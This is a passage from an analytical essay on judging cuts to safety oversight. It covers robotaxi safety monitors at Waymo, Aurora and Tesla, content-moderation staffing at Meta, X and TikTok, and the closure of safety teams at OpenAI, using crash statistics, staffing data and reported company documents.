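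Google had the same problem in 2013, when it let employees use its self-driving cars to commute. It told them to watch the road, but they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Wired reports that Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to aim for cars that need no human backup.

If an early car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its alert monitor catches 95% of them, one gets through every 20,000 miles. If a later car makes one every 100,000 miles and its bored monitor catches half, one gets through every 200,000 miles. Removing the later car's monitor doubles the number that get through, but that car is still five times safer than the early one was with an alert monitor. For the same wages, the early monitor catches 190 mistakes every 200,000 miles, and the later one catches only one.

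Monitors can also cause accidents. One Uber operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, though hitting the oncoming vehicle would probably have been worse.

This argument works only if the car rarely makes dangerous mistakes, which was not true of Uber's cars. An operator who looks away a third of the time still sees the road for the other two-thirds, and that matters a lot in a car that may need help every 13 miles. A monitored car is most dangerous when it is good enough to bore the monitor but still makes serious mistakes. A company in that position can fix the monitoring with cameras, shorter shifts and a second person. If it wants to argue that its monitors add nothing, it should measure how often they catch a failure, for example by staging failures on a closed track.

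### Waymo's evidence, before and after

Waymo has the best crash record of any robotaxi company, but most of the evidence came after it had removed the monitors. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and announced its first million miles without anyone in the driver's seat in early 2023. Those miles included two collisions serious enough to report to the police. The upper bound on the rate of such collisions was therefore 6.3 per million miles, which left too much uncertainty to conclude much. Waymo's decision to start without drivers rested on evidence such as simulations of fatal crashes and tests of how well its cars avoid collisions, and on using a small fleet in a familiar area.

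By October 2023, Waymo's driverless miles had themselves become convincing evidence of safety. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted 7.14 million of them in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.80. That is three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. If Waymo's cars had been no safer than human drivers, the chance of three or fewer crashes would have been about three in a million.

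Waymo's latest comparison covers more than 220 million miles in five areas up to the end of March 2026. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, 82% fewer that set off an airbag and 82% fewer with any reported injury, regardless of fault, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). EVwire gave the differences as numbers of crashes, which can be used with these percentages to calculate the totals.

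| Kind of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Implied human total | Implied Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 45 | about 48 | about 3 |
| Airbag | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so the count could be low partly by chance. But the upper bound for three events is about 7.8, which is still 84% below the human benchmark of 48, so chance alone can't explain the gap. For the gap to disappear, the benchmark would also have to be about six times too high.

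The totals don't separate out deaths, and 220 million miles is too few to judge the death rate. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound on that rate would be about 1.4 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate of roughly 1.2.

### Disputes over the crash data

When Waymo's total had reached 170 million miles, Hawkins reported that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete. Part of the problem is the federal reporting system, which regulators designed mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. IIHS, an American institute that studies road safety, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, or whether a human driver was on board during those miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for companies that don't.

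Waymo's researchers therefore take crash counts from the federal reports, mileage from the company's own records and the human benchmark from state data. A later study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, also sorts the crashes into 11 types. This is a useful check because a car could have few crashes overall and still be worse than people at avoiding cyclists, for example.

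The benchmark is the easiest part to dispute. The June figures imply that human drivers would have had about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, while the 2023 study used 2.8. Waymo has since moved into new cities, and the benchmark also depends on how researchers adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's comparison is based on surface streets, so it doesn't show how the cars perform on motorways. A sceptic could also ask for a tougher standard, such as a sober, attentive driver in a new car, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars.

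None of this seems likely to reverse the result for injuries. At the 2023 benchmark, human drivers would still have had about 616 injury crashes in 220 million miles, four times Waymo's implied total. The title of the IIHS paper shows that an institute outside the company reached the same broad conclusion. The dispute matters more for companies with fewer miles, because a change in the benchmark can determine whether their cars look safer than human drivers.

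### The observer in Aurora's trucks

Aurora launched a driverless truck service between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025, with an observer riding in the back seat on some trips. Less than three weeks later, it moved the observer to the driver's seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said in a statement quoted by Trucking Dive that PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for somebody there "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform".

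Aurora said it was confident that the trucks did not need this person. It cited a safety case covering nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and more than 6,000 driverless miles on the route. The miles add almost no evidence because, by the rule of three, 6,000 miles without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as one every 2,000 miles. So the claim rests on the safety case, and Aurora deserves credit for having one before the launch.

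PACCAR's request concerned the truck, so it doesn't show that Aurora's software was unready. But a driverless truck has to handle failing parts as well as traffic. Aurora said its system could pull over safely by itself. PACCAR, which knew the parts best and would share the blame for a crash, still preferred to have a person in the seat. Anyone reviewing a safety case can usefully check whether the companies that supplied the vehicle and its main components have agreed to it.

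The observer's role is also unclear. Aurora wrote that the observer would not operate the truck, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. If the observer can intervene, the truck again has a safety driver under another name, and Aurora should not count those trips as driverless miles. If not, putting a person back in the truck adds little safety.

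### Tesla's first million miles

If the "zero notable incidents" in Tesla's first 380,000 miles without a monitor meant no injury crashes, the upper bound on the injury crash rate in July 2026 was 7.9 per million miles, almost three times the human benchmark of 2.8. Those miles alone could not have justified the apparent removal of the remaining Austin monitors in August. Tesla would have needed other evidence, such as an analysis of what its cars would have done if monitors had not stepped in.

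If Tesla had no injury crashes by the millionth mile, in early September, the upper bound on its injury crash rate would be 3 per million miles. That is just above the benchmark of 2.8 but below the 3.9 implied by Waymo's latest figures, so Tesla would fail the first test and pass the second. A single injury crash would raise the bound to 4.7, and Tesla would fail both. Even that result would not show that its cars are worse than human drivers, because a million miles is too few to tell.

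Tesla, like Waymo, has to send crash reports to the federal regulator, and these are a better source than the word "notable". To calculate a crash rate from them, an outsider should count only crashes with no monitor on board and divide by the unsupervised miles for the same dates and cities. Crashes with a monitor present belong in a separate calculation, because the monitor may have prevented others. Tesla's headline mileage total isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show how many miles were driven in each city, with another Tesla following, or with a remote driver connected.

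Tesla's sequence otherwise resembles Waymo's, since both began with a few cars and expanded. Waymo published its miles, its crashes and a human benchmark so that outsiders could check each stage. Tesla could easily do the same, and if its cars are as good as Musk says, the figures would persuade investors better than removing safety monitors does.

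## Judging cuts to content moderation and trust and safety teams

A social platform that cuts moderators can't show investors visible evidence of progress, such as an empty seat in a robotaxi, so it usually says it has become more efficient or that software now does the work better. If it says so on the day it publishes results, the share price is even harder to interpret than Tesla's was, because investors are also reacting to the results.

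### Two days in Meta's share price

Two episodes at Meta, formerly Facebook, appear to show investors punishing safety spending and rewarding cuts. On 26 July 2018 the shares fell 19% to $176.26, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion, according to *Facebook shares sink on perfect storm of bad news* (2018). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had just told investors that spending on security would have "a significant impact on our profitability". On 2 February 2023 the shares closed about 23% higher after he declared a "Year of Efficiency".

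In 2018, however, much of the bad news was about revenue. Facebook's shares dropped by as much as 10% in after-hours trading when it published results that missed revenue forecasts. According to the magazine CFO, they were down 20.2% after the finance chief, David Wehner, warned that revenue growth would slow sharply in each of the next two quarters. Facebook also expected its operating margin to fall from 50% in 2017 to the mid-30s.

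Safety spending partly explained the lower margin. Facebook's quarterly costs had risen 50% in a year to $7.4 billion, partly because of spending on security and policing content, according to the News Media Association's *Facebook Share Value Plunges After Growth Warning*. In 2017 the company had promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000. If the 10,000 extra people cost $50,000 each, they added $500 million a year. At 20 times earnings, that would take $10 billion off the company's value, about a tenth of what it lost. Including new software and computing would raise the estimate. But Zuckerberg had given investors a similar warning in November 2017, so the share price should already have reflected much of this spending.

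The 2023 rise in Meta's share price also had several causes. Wagner (2023) reported that the shares were on track for their biggest gain in ten years, and NewsDay put the day's peak at 27%. Meta had announced a $40 billion share buyback, given a sales forecast that could beat expectations, and cut its planned costs for the year by $5 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta stuns Street with lower costs, big buyback, upbeat sales* (2023). The day's gain was worth roughly $90 billion. A lasting saving of $5 billion a year, valued at 20 times earnings, would be worth about that much before tax, so investors may well have been responding mainly to lower costs.

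But Meta did not present these as cuts to safety. Quartz's *Meta’s muted earnings are eclipsed by its cost-cutting commitment* attributes the saving to slower growth in payroll and in the cost of revenue, and Zuckerberg spoke of removing middle managers and giving engineers AI tools. Safety staff were among those who lost their jobs around that time, though investors could not see this. According to an internal plan for the first half of 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about brand rights. Reuters obtained the plan, and its articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. This fits Stein's argument better than the idea that the cuts were a signal, because investors rewarded the total saving and managers could get part of it from cuts that investors did not see.

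A better test would use a day when Meta announced cuts to moderation but no financial results, such as 19 March 2026, when it said it would rely less on outside moderators. If investors expected this to save $1 billion a year and valued those savings at $20 billion, the shares of a company worth $1.5 trillion would rise by only 1.3%. That is too close to an ordinary day's movement to show that the announcement caused it.

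### Staff numbers at X

Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later made the company report how many safety staff it had on the day before the purchase and at the end of May 2023. The regulator published the answers in January 2024.

| Group | Before the purchase | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
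| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

The cut among engineers, who build the tools that find abuse, was much deeper than the 30% overall cut. A company replacing moderators with software would probably want more of these engineers, so the figures are evidence against automation as the reason for the cuts.

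The eSafety figures don't show that X singled out safety. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the whole company had shrunk from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, or by roughly 80%. The number of safety engineers therefore fell at about the same rate as the rest of the staff, and the number of moderators fell at a lower rate. The figures also don't separate layoffs from resignations, and many employees left in November 2022 after Musk told them to commit to long hours or go.

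X continued to cut moderators long after the first layoffs. According to Social Media Today, the number it reports under EU rules fell from 2,294 in late 2023 to 1,059 in its report for the second half of 2025, a drop of 54%. The first figure is close to the 2,356 moderators X had worldwide in May 2023, so it probably includes people outside Europe who moderate posts in English. A regulator who assumed they all worked in Europe would greatly overestimate Europe's share of X's moderators.

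X's moderation staff declined unevenly. EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation* reported that the European Commission had questioned X about a cut of almost 20% and about covering fewer EU languages. Social Media Today reported that X added 211 moderation staff in another reporting period. X has also been losing users in the EU, though Social Media Today described the latest declines as slight. X would have had to lose more than half its EU audience to keep the same number of moderators per user.

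### A company without a share price

Musk took X off the stock market when he bought it, so X cut its trust and safety staff without a share price to lift or quarterly forecasts to meet. The $44 billion purchase also left it with about $13 billion of debt. During the first layoffs, Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. That would explain a company-wide cut even if X wasn't trying to signal anything to outsiders.

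Musk's opinions may have mattered too. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, a network of digital rights groups, notes that Musk recast moderation as "censorship" and that X reinstated suspended accounts. But X cut engineers more deeply than moderators, the opposite of what we would expect if ideology had determined who lost their jobs first. Ideology better explains the changes to X's rules. It may also explain why X later halved its number of moderators, but so may the debt, the smaller audience, or X's preference for Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts.

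X still had investors after it left the stock market. Several had joined Musk in the purchase, and banks held loans that they wanted to sell. Lenders would have welcomed the savings, whatever the cuts implied about X's software, because X needed cash to pay interest. Without evidence that X presented the cuts to investors or lenders as technical progress, debt explains them better than an effort to signal progress. Outsiders therefore can't assume that equally deep cuts at a listed company were made because of the stock market.

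The cuts may not have saved X much. Assuming each job cost $50,000 a year, losing 1,213 safety jobs by May 2023 would have saved about $61 million a year. In August 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, claiming that its work had cost the platform "tens of millions of dollars" by driving away advertisers. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024. If X's figure was right, and the advertisers left because of the hateful posts CCDH had described, X may have lost about as much from weaker moderation as it saved in wages.

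### Where TikTok's moderation went

TikTok has repeatedly cut moderators since October 2024, when it laid off several hundred people, many of them in Malaysia. It cut jobs in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025 and announced cuts in London that August. In July 2026 it laid off trust and safety staff in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). TikTok did not tell the newspaper how many people in Singapore were affected, so outsiders cannot compare staffing before and after the cuts.

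TikTok presents these cuts as automation. TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* reported that the company was dismissing hundreds of moderators as part of a move to AI. But Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, described hundreds of layoffs in Ireland and Spain by platforms that were both adopting AI and moving some of the work elsewhere. At least some of these cuts therefore count as relocation or outsourcing, as some of the London cuts did.

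When TikTok announced the London cuts, it said automation already identified and took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That percentage is poor evidence that moderators are unnecessary, because cutting moderators can raise it. Suppose software removes 85 harmful videos and people remove another 15. If TikTok lays off most of the people and the rest find only five, the software's share rises from 85% to 94%, although the software is no better and ten more harmful videos stay up. A useful figure would be the share of all harmful videos, reported or not, that TikTok removes.

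Investor pressure is hard to see at TikTok because its parent, ByteDance, is not listed, although private investors still put a value on it. The London cuts could also have been a response to union organising, rather than to investors or software, because TikTok announced them a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition. However, TikTok was cutting moderators in other countries too. The dismissed workers are fighting back, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

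### Meta's case for replacing reviewers

Meta has changed its position on automated moderation. In January 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, so Meta shifted its automated scanning towards serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Fourteen months later, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement and that the company would use fewer outside vendors.

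The two positions are compatible if the new software is much better. Older filters sort posts into categories and often misclassify satire or new slang, whereas large language models can use more of the context. Meta reported early results in which its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Meta said the AI also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. The software may have caught more solicitation simply because it examined more posts than people had time for, but the lower mistake rate suggests that it also classified them more accurately.

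There are good reasons to automate some content moderation. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered around 80 languages. Where a language had few or no moderators, even mediocre software could be an improvement. Software can also spare people from watching graphic videos all day.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sensibly commits the company to switch to the AI only when it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all of Meta's tests. These tests compare the AI's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. However, Meta doesn't give the values of its "specific accuracy benchmarks", so an outsider can't tell whether a model passed easily, barely passed, or passed after Meta lowered the benchmark.

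The switch has also been faster than the announcement suggested. In March, Meta spoke of early tests and a change over "the next few years". *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was already doing half of the company's content review by June. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported a target of having AI handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

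The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of the same Financial Times report, dates the first half of the switch to 2025. Meta defends the switch by citing tests run since March 2026, in which its models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. If The Decoder's date is right, these tests came too late to justify that first half. Meta may have had earlier tests, but it would need to publish them to show that it had evidence before the switch began.

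A 13% improvement is also modest. For every 100 decisions human reviewers get wrong, the models get 87 wrong. Errors may also become more systematic, which the average would not show. If a thousand reviewers occasionally misunderstand a slang term, some posts that use it will stay up, but a model that misclassifies the term may remove them all. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, has raised concerns about systematic errors affecting millions of decisions, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). The OECD classed the change as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had yet documented actual harm. One Meta insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

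### Savings, or proof that the AI works?

Many of the people who lose their jobs are not on Meta's payroll. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) noted that the company has long paid firms such as Accenture for moderators. Meta's own headcount therefore won't show these cuts.

The Financial Times reported that automated review should save Meta billions of dollars a year, while Meta says its reason for the change is quality. Savings that large would probably have to include costs other than moderators' wages, or much more expensive staff. If each moderator costs $40,000 a year, Meta would have to cut 50,000 of them to save $2 billion, but it has put its entire safety and security workforce at about 40,000, including contractors.

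Meta might also want to show investors that its AI is useful, since in 2025 it planned up to $72 billion of capital spending, much of it for AI. It recently told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A model that handles most of Facebook's content review would help Meta justify that spending. But this is only a possible motive, and in its March announcement Meta addressed users, promised them fewer mistakes, and did not mention savings.

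Meta was cutting staff throughout the company at the time. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* described Project OT, a plan to have AI agents do much of its employees' work. Arise News reported that Zuckerberg cancelled a second round of layoffs in May 2026, hours before the first, in which Meta dismissed about 10% of its workforce. Internal data had reportedly shown that the agents were not delivering the expected gains. Meta confirmed that cutting costs was one of the project's aims.

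According to APC, the layoffs included people on Meta's integrity teams, which do much of its trust and safety work. Without cut rates for each department, an outsider can't tell whether Meta singled out those teams. The cancelled round shows that Meta is willing to abandon a cut when the software falls short of expectations, which slightly strengthens its claim to test before it replaces people. But Meta went ahead with the first round after seeing the same disappointing data.

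Meta has also automated an earlier safety check. People used to review new features for risks to privacy, to children and of spreading misinformation, according to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). The Decoder reported a plan to automate 90% of these checks, in which AI would assess risks from questionnaires that product teams fill in. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep a separate process for EU products. A product team that has overlooked a danger won't mention it in the questionnaire. A human reviewer might ask about it, but only with enough time and knowledge of the product.

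### What Meta's error figures measure

Meta publishes more about its mistakes than it used to, but the figures are easy to misread. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) showed that about one in ten removals was wrong. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content. These figures can both be true because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all content. If Meta removes 1,000 out of 100,000 posts and 100 of those removals are mistakes, the mistakes make up 10% of removals but only 0.1% of all posts.

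A fall in the number of mistakes can also mean that Meta is doing less moderation. By August 2025 it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). If a company removes 1,000 posts and gets 100 wrong, then removes only 250 and gets 25 wrong, it has made 75% fewer mistakes without getting better at judging posts. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a fairer measure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Although AI had taken over much of the work by then, precision was little better than in 2025, when one in ten removals was reported to be wrong.

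Meta also reports prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Prevalence reflects how much harmful content Meta misses, which precision doesn't measure. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits large language models, and the drop supports its case for them. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta blamed on world events.

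The prevalence of violent content on Facebook had also increased in early 2025, from a range starting at 0.06%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Prevalence therefore roughly tripled in about 18 months. But the later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, because Meta has changed how it trains reviewers and labels its samples. Meta cited those changes to explain an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025.

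Meta now also uses AI to help measure prevalence, which could hide moderation errors. If the software that removes posts doesn't recognise a new slur, similar software checking the sample may miss it too, and measured prevalence would stay flat while users see more abuse. To guard against this, people who haven't seen the software's results should label part of the sample. There is no such measure for misinformation. Meta (2026) told British MPs in May that it can't give prevalence figures for it in the same way.

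### The limit on lost scam revenue

Removing scam ads costs a platform advertising revenue as well as moderators' wages. Reuters obtained documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In December 2024, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. One of the new AI systems reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. If that reduction applied to all 15 billion, users would still see about 14 billion a day.

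According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year. The limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it also counted revenue lost when the team blocked harmless ads by mistake. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried higher legal risk, so the team could have stopped at most about 4% of that revenue.

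Fortune (2025) described the 0.15% as the most Meta was willing to lose to fight suspicious advertisers. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but did not give a corrected figure.

Other documents give some support to Stone's account of the limit. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the supposed limit, so either the limit applied to only part of Meta's work against scams, or Meta did not intend to enforce it strictly. Even so, staff had reason to hold back, because the team's manager wrote "Let's be cautious" and referred to "specific revenue guardrails".

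In the earlier model, a company weighed the wages it saved against the loss it risked. In content moderation, weaker enforcement also preserves revenue, so a platform could want less enforcement even if its safety staff worked for free. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but according to one document, its revenue from the legally riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. A fine changes this calculation only if it exceeds that revenue or brings other costs.

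Investors appear in these documents only indirectly, through Meta's worry that a sudden loss of scam revenue could affect its business projections. This resembles the pressure that Graham and colleagues found among finance executives, who would give up long-term value to avoid missing a target. Meta had good reason to keep the limit private, so this worry is not evidence that it wanted investors to see weaker enforcement as technical progress.

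Meta was also short of staff and computing power for this work. Reuters reported that layoffs had hindered enforcement and that managers had told safety staff to "keep the lights on" while money went to virtual reality and AI. Stone replied that Meta had since substantially expanded the staff who work on scam ads, and that user reports of them had fallen 58% in 18 months. That drop may reflect fewer scams, but users may also have given up on reporting them. According to an internal Meta document, the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages in 2023.

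### Harm after the cuts

Several studies found more hate speech on X after Musk's purchase. According to APC, CCDH counted 58% more slurs for gay men and 62% more for transgender people. CCDH also counted more than 26,000 uses of a racist insult against Black people. Such counts include posts that quote or condemn a slur, and they can rise simply because people post more, unless they are compared with the total number of posts. Amnesty International and two American advocacy groups surveyed LGBTQ activists and organisations, who reported more abuse. Their answers are good evidence of what prominent people experienced, but not of how common abuse was among all users.

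*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey et al., 2025) tracked English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before, and likes on hateful posts doubled. The increase lasted until at least May 2023, so it was not just a brief celebration by users who expected looser rules. But hate speech had begun to rise just before the purchase, when X still had all its moderators, so the study does not attribute the increase to any particular policy.

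Even a perfect count of hateful posts could not isolate the effect of staffing, because Musk changed other things at the same time. X let banned users return, sold verification badges to anyone, and lost advertisers and users. Restored accounts could have produced more hate speech even if every moderator had stayed. Musk's statements may also have encouraged people who had previously kept quiet.

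At Meta, new rules also changed what counted as a violation. Suppose 8 of every 10,000 views are of hateful posts, and the company then decides to allow a kind of post that accounts for three of those views. Measured prevalence falls from 0.08% to 0.05%, although users see what they saw before. If moderators leave in the same month and views of hateful posts that still break the rules rise by two per 10,000, measured prevalence is 0.07%. The company can report an improvement on the original 0.08% while users see more hate than before. A researcher would have to apply the old rules to posts from both periods to find the increase.

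To separate the effects of staffing and policy, a researcher would need a cut that affected some users and not others while the rules stayed the same. X's loss of moderators in some EU languages might provide one. Suppose views of hateful content rose from 10 to 16 per 10,000 in the languages that lost their moderators and from 10 to 13 in those that kept them. The difference of 3 per 10,000 would estimate what the lost moderators had prevented. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, an election had increased abuse in one group of languages, so the researcher would also need to check that the two groups had followed similar trends before the cut.

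Meta's work on Chinese advertisers comes closest to such a comparison. In 2024, ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content made up about 19% of its more than $18 billion in advertising revenue from China. A dedicated team and stronger enforcement cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team after what one document called "follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that Meta always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

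The share of sales from banned ads halved when the team started work and rose from 9% to 16% after Meta disbanded it, which is strong evidence that the crackdown worked. At 2024 sales, that increase is worth about $1.3 billion a year. But when Meta disbanded the team, it also let new Chinese advertising agencies back onto its platforms, and it shelved other measures that had worked in tests, so losing the team explains only part of the increase.

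## Judging the closure of safety teams at AI companies

After Meta disbanded the team that policed its Chinese advertisers, the share of ads that broke its rules rose, which gave outsiders a rough idea of what the team had been preventing. There is no such figure when an AI company closes a safety team. Evaluation staff look mainly for rare and severe dangers, so a company might stop looking for them and see nothing go wrong for years.

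Investors might take such a closure as a sign that managers now focus only on products the company can sell, but they are unlikely to take it as proof that the models have become harmless. If AI companies close safety teams to please investors, they probably want to give this impression of focus before a funding round or a stock market listing.

### What a safety team costs

Saving on wages explains very little about why an AI company would close a safety team, and a company that moves the staff to other teams doesn't save their wages at all. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). That is about $1.2 million per employee a year, or more if the company had fewer staff in the first half. At that rate, a team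 of seven costs about $8 million a year and a team of 30 about $36 million. By comparison, Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

The possible gain from investors is much larger. A listing could value OpenAI at around $1 trillion, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A reorganisation that raised that value by 0.1% would add $1 billion, about 120 times the yearly cost of a seven-person team. An event study could not detect an effect that small, and OpenAI had no listed shares when it made the changes described below.

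No AI company is known to publish a regular count of its safety staff. One of the few estimates comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. This is one person's estimate, made four months after he left the company, and it excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products.

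Independent safety ratings don't reliably reflect cuts to safety teams. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. OpenAI rose from a C in July 2025 to a C+ that December, while Anthropic stayed at C+ and Elon Musk's company xAI at D. The grades cover areas such as risk assessment, governance and published safety plans, so a company could halve its safety team and keep its grade.

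### OpenAI's four teams

OpenAI has the longest record of closing safety teams. In July 2023 it set up the superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. That computing power would have cost far more than the team's wages.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the work into its wider research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power. If so, OpenAI had made the more important cut earlier, when it withheld that computing power, and closing the team freed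 little more.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and the company moved the other members to different departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish.

OpenAI created the mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch. Promoting a mission is different from testing models, so a count of safety staff based on what people do might not include all seven.

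The fourth team, Preparedness, dates from late 2023. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and developed ways to prevent them.

| Team | When it ended | What happened to its leaders | Where the other staff or the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Both resigned | Wider research |
| AGI readiness | October 2024 | Resigned | Other departments |
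| Mission alignment | Early 2026 | Became chief futurist, then left that summer | Other teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026, though OpenAI denies that it ended | Moved to research on self-improving AI | Existing teams, by subject |

None of the published accounts describes a layoff, so OpenAI stood to save little in wages from any of these closures. This rules out cost-cutting, the most common innocent explanation for a job cut. Headcount is also a poor measure of what changed, because OpenAI could keep everyone from a closed team while fewer of them worked on safety.

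### When a resignation counts as a cut

Kokotajlo described the departures of 2024 as people "sort of individually giving up", not as a coordinated purge. But a company that doesn't replace people who resign has still cut their posts, so an outsider should look for job listings and new appointments in the months after they leave.

Managers can also cause resignations by withholding what people need to do their jobs. A researcher who expects a fifth of the company's computing power and receives much less may leave voluntarily, but the manager's decision to withhold it led to the resignation. Evidence of this would be a broken promise or a loss of authority before the researcher resigned.

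A resignation can also be a signal from someone who has seen the inside of the company. People should be less willing to give up a job that pays $1.2 million a year over a minor complaint, but they give up much less if a competitor offers similar pay. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Such a move could reflect worry about OpenAI, a better offer, or both. When a safety researcher moves to another AI company, the field as a whole may lose nothing.

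Whether these losses did harm depends partly on how near the dangers are. Goldman notes that three prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered fears of AI threatening humanity overblown. If they were right, the people OpenAI lost had no such threat to prevent. However, researchers who worked on distant risks also produced some of the best methods for controlling the models already on sale. The view is also less convincing in one respect now that OpenAI rates one of its own models as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems.

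### What is in dispute about Preparedness

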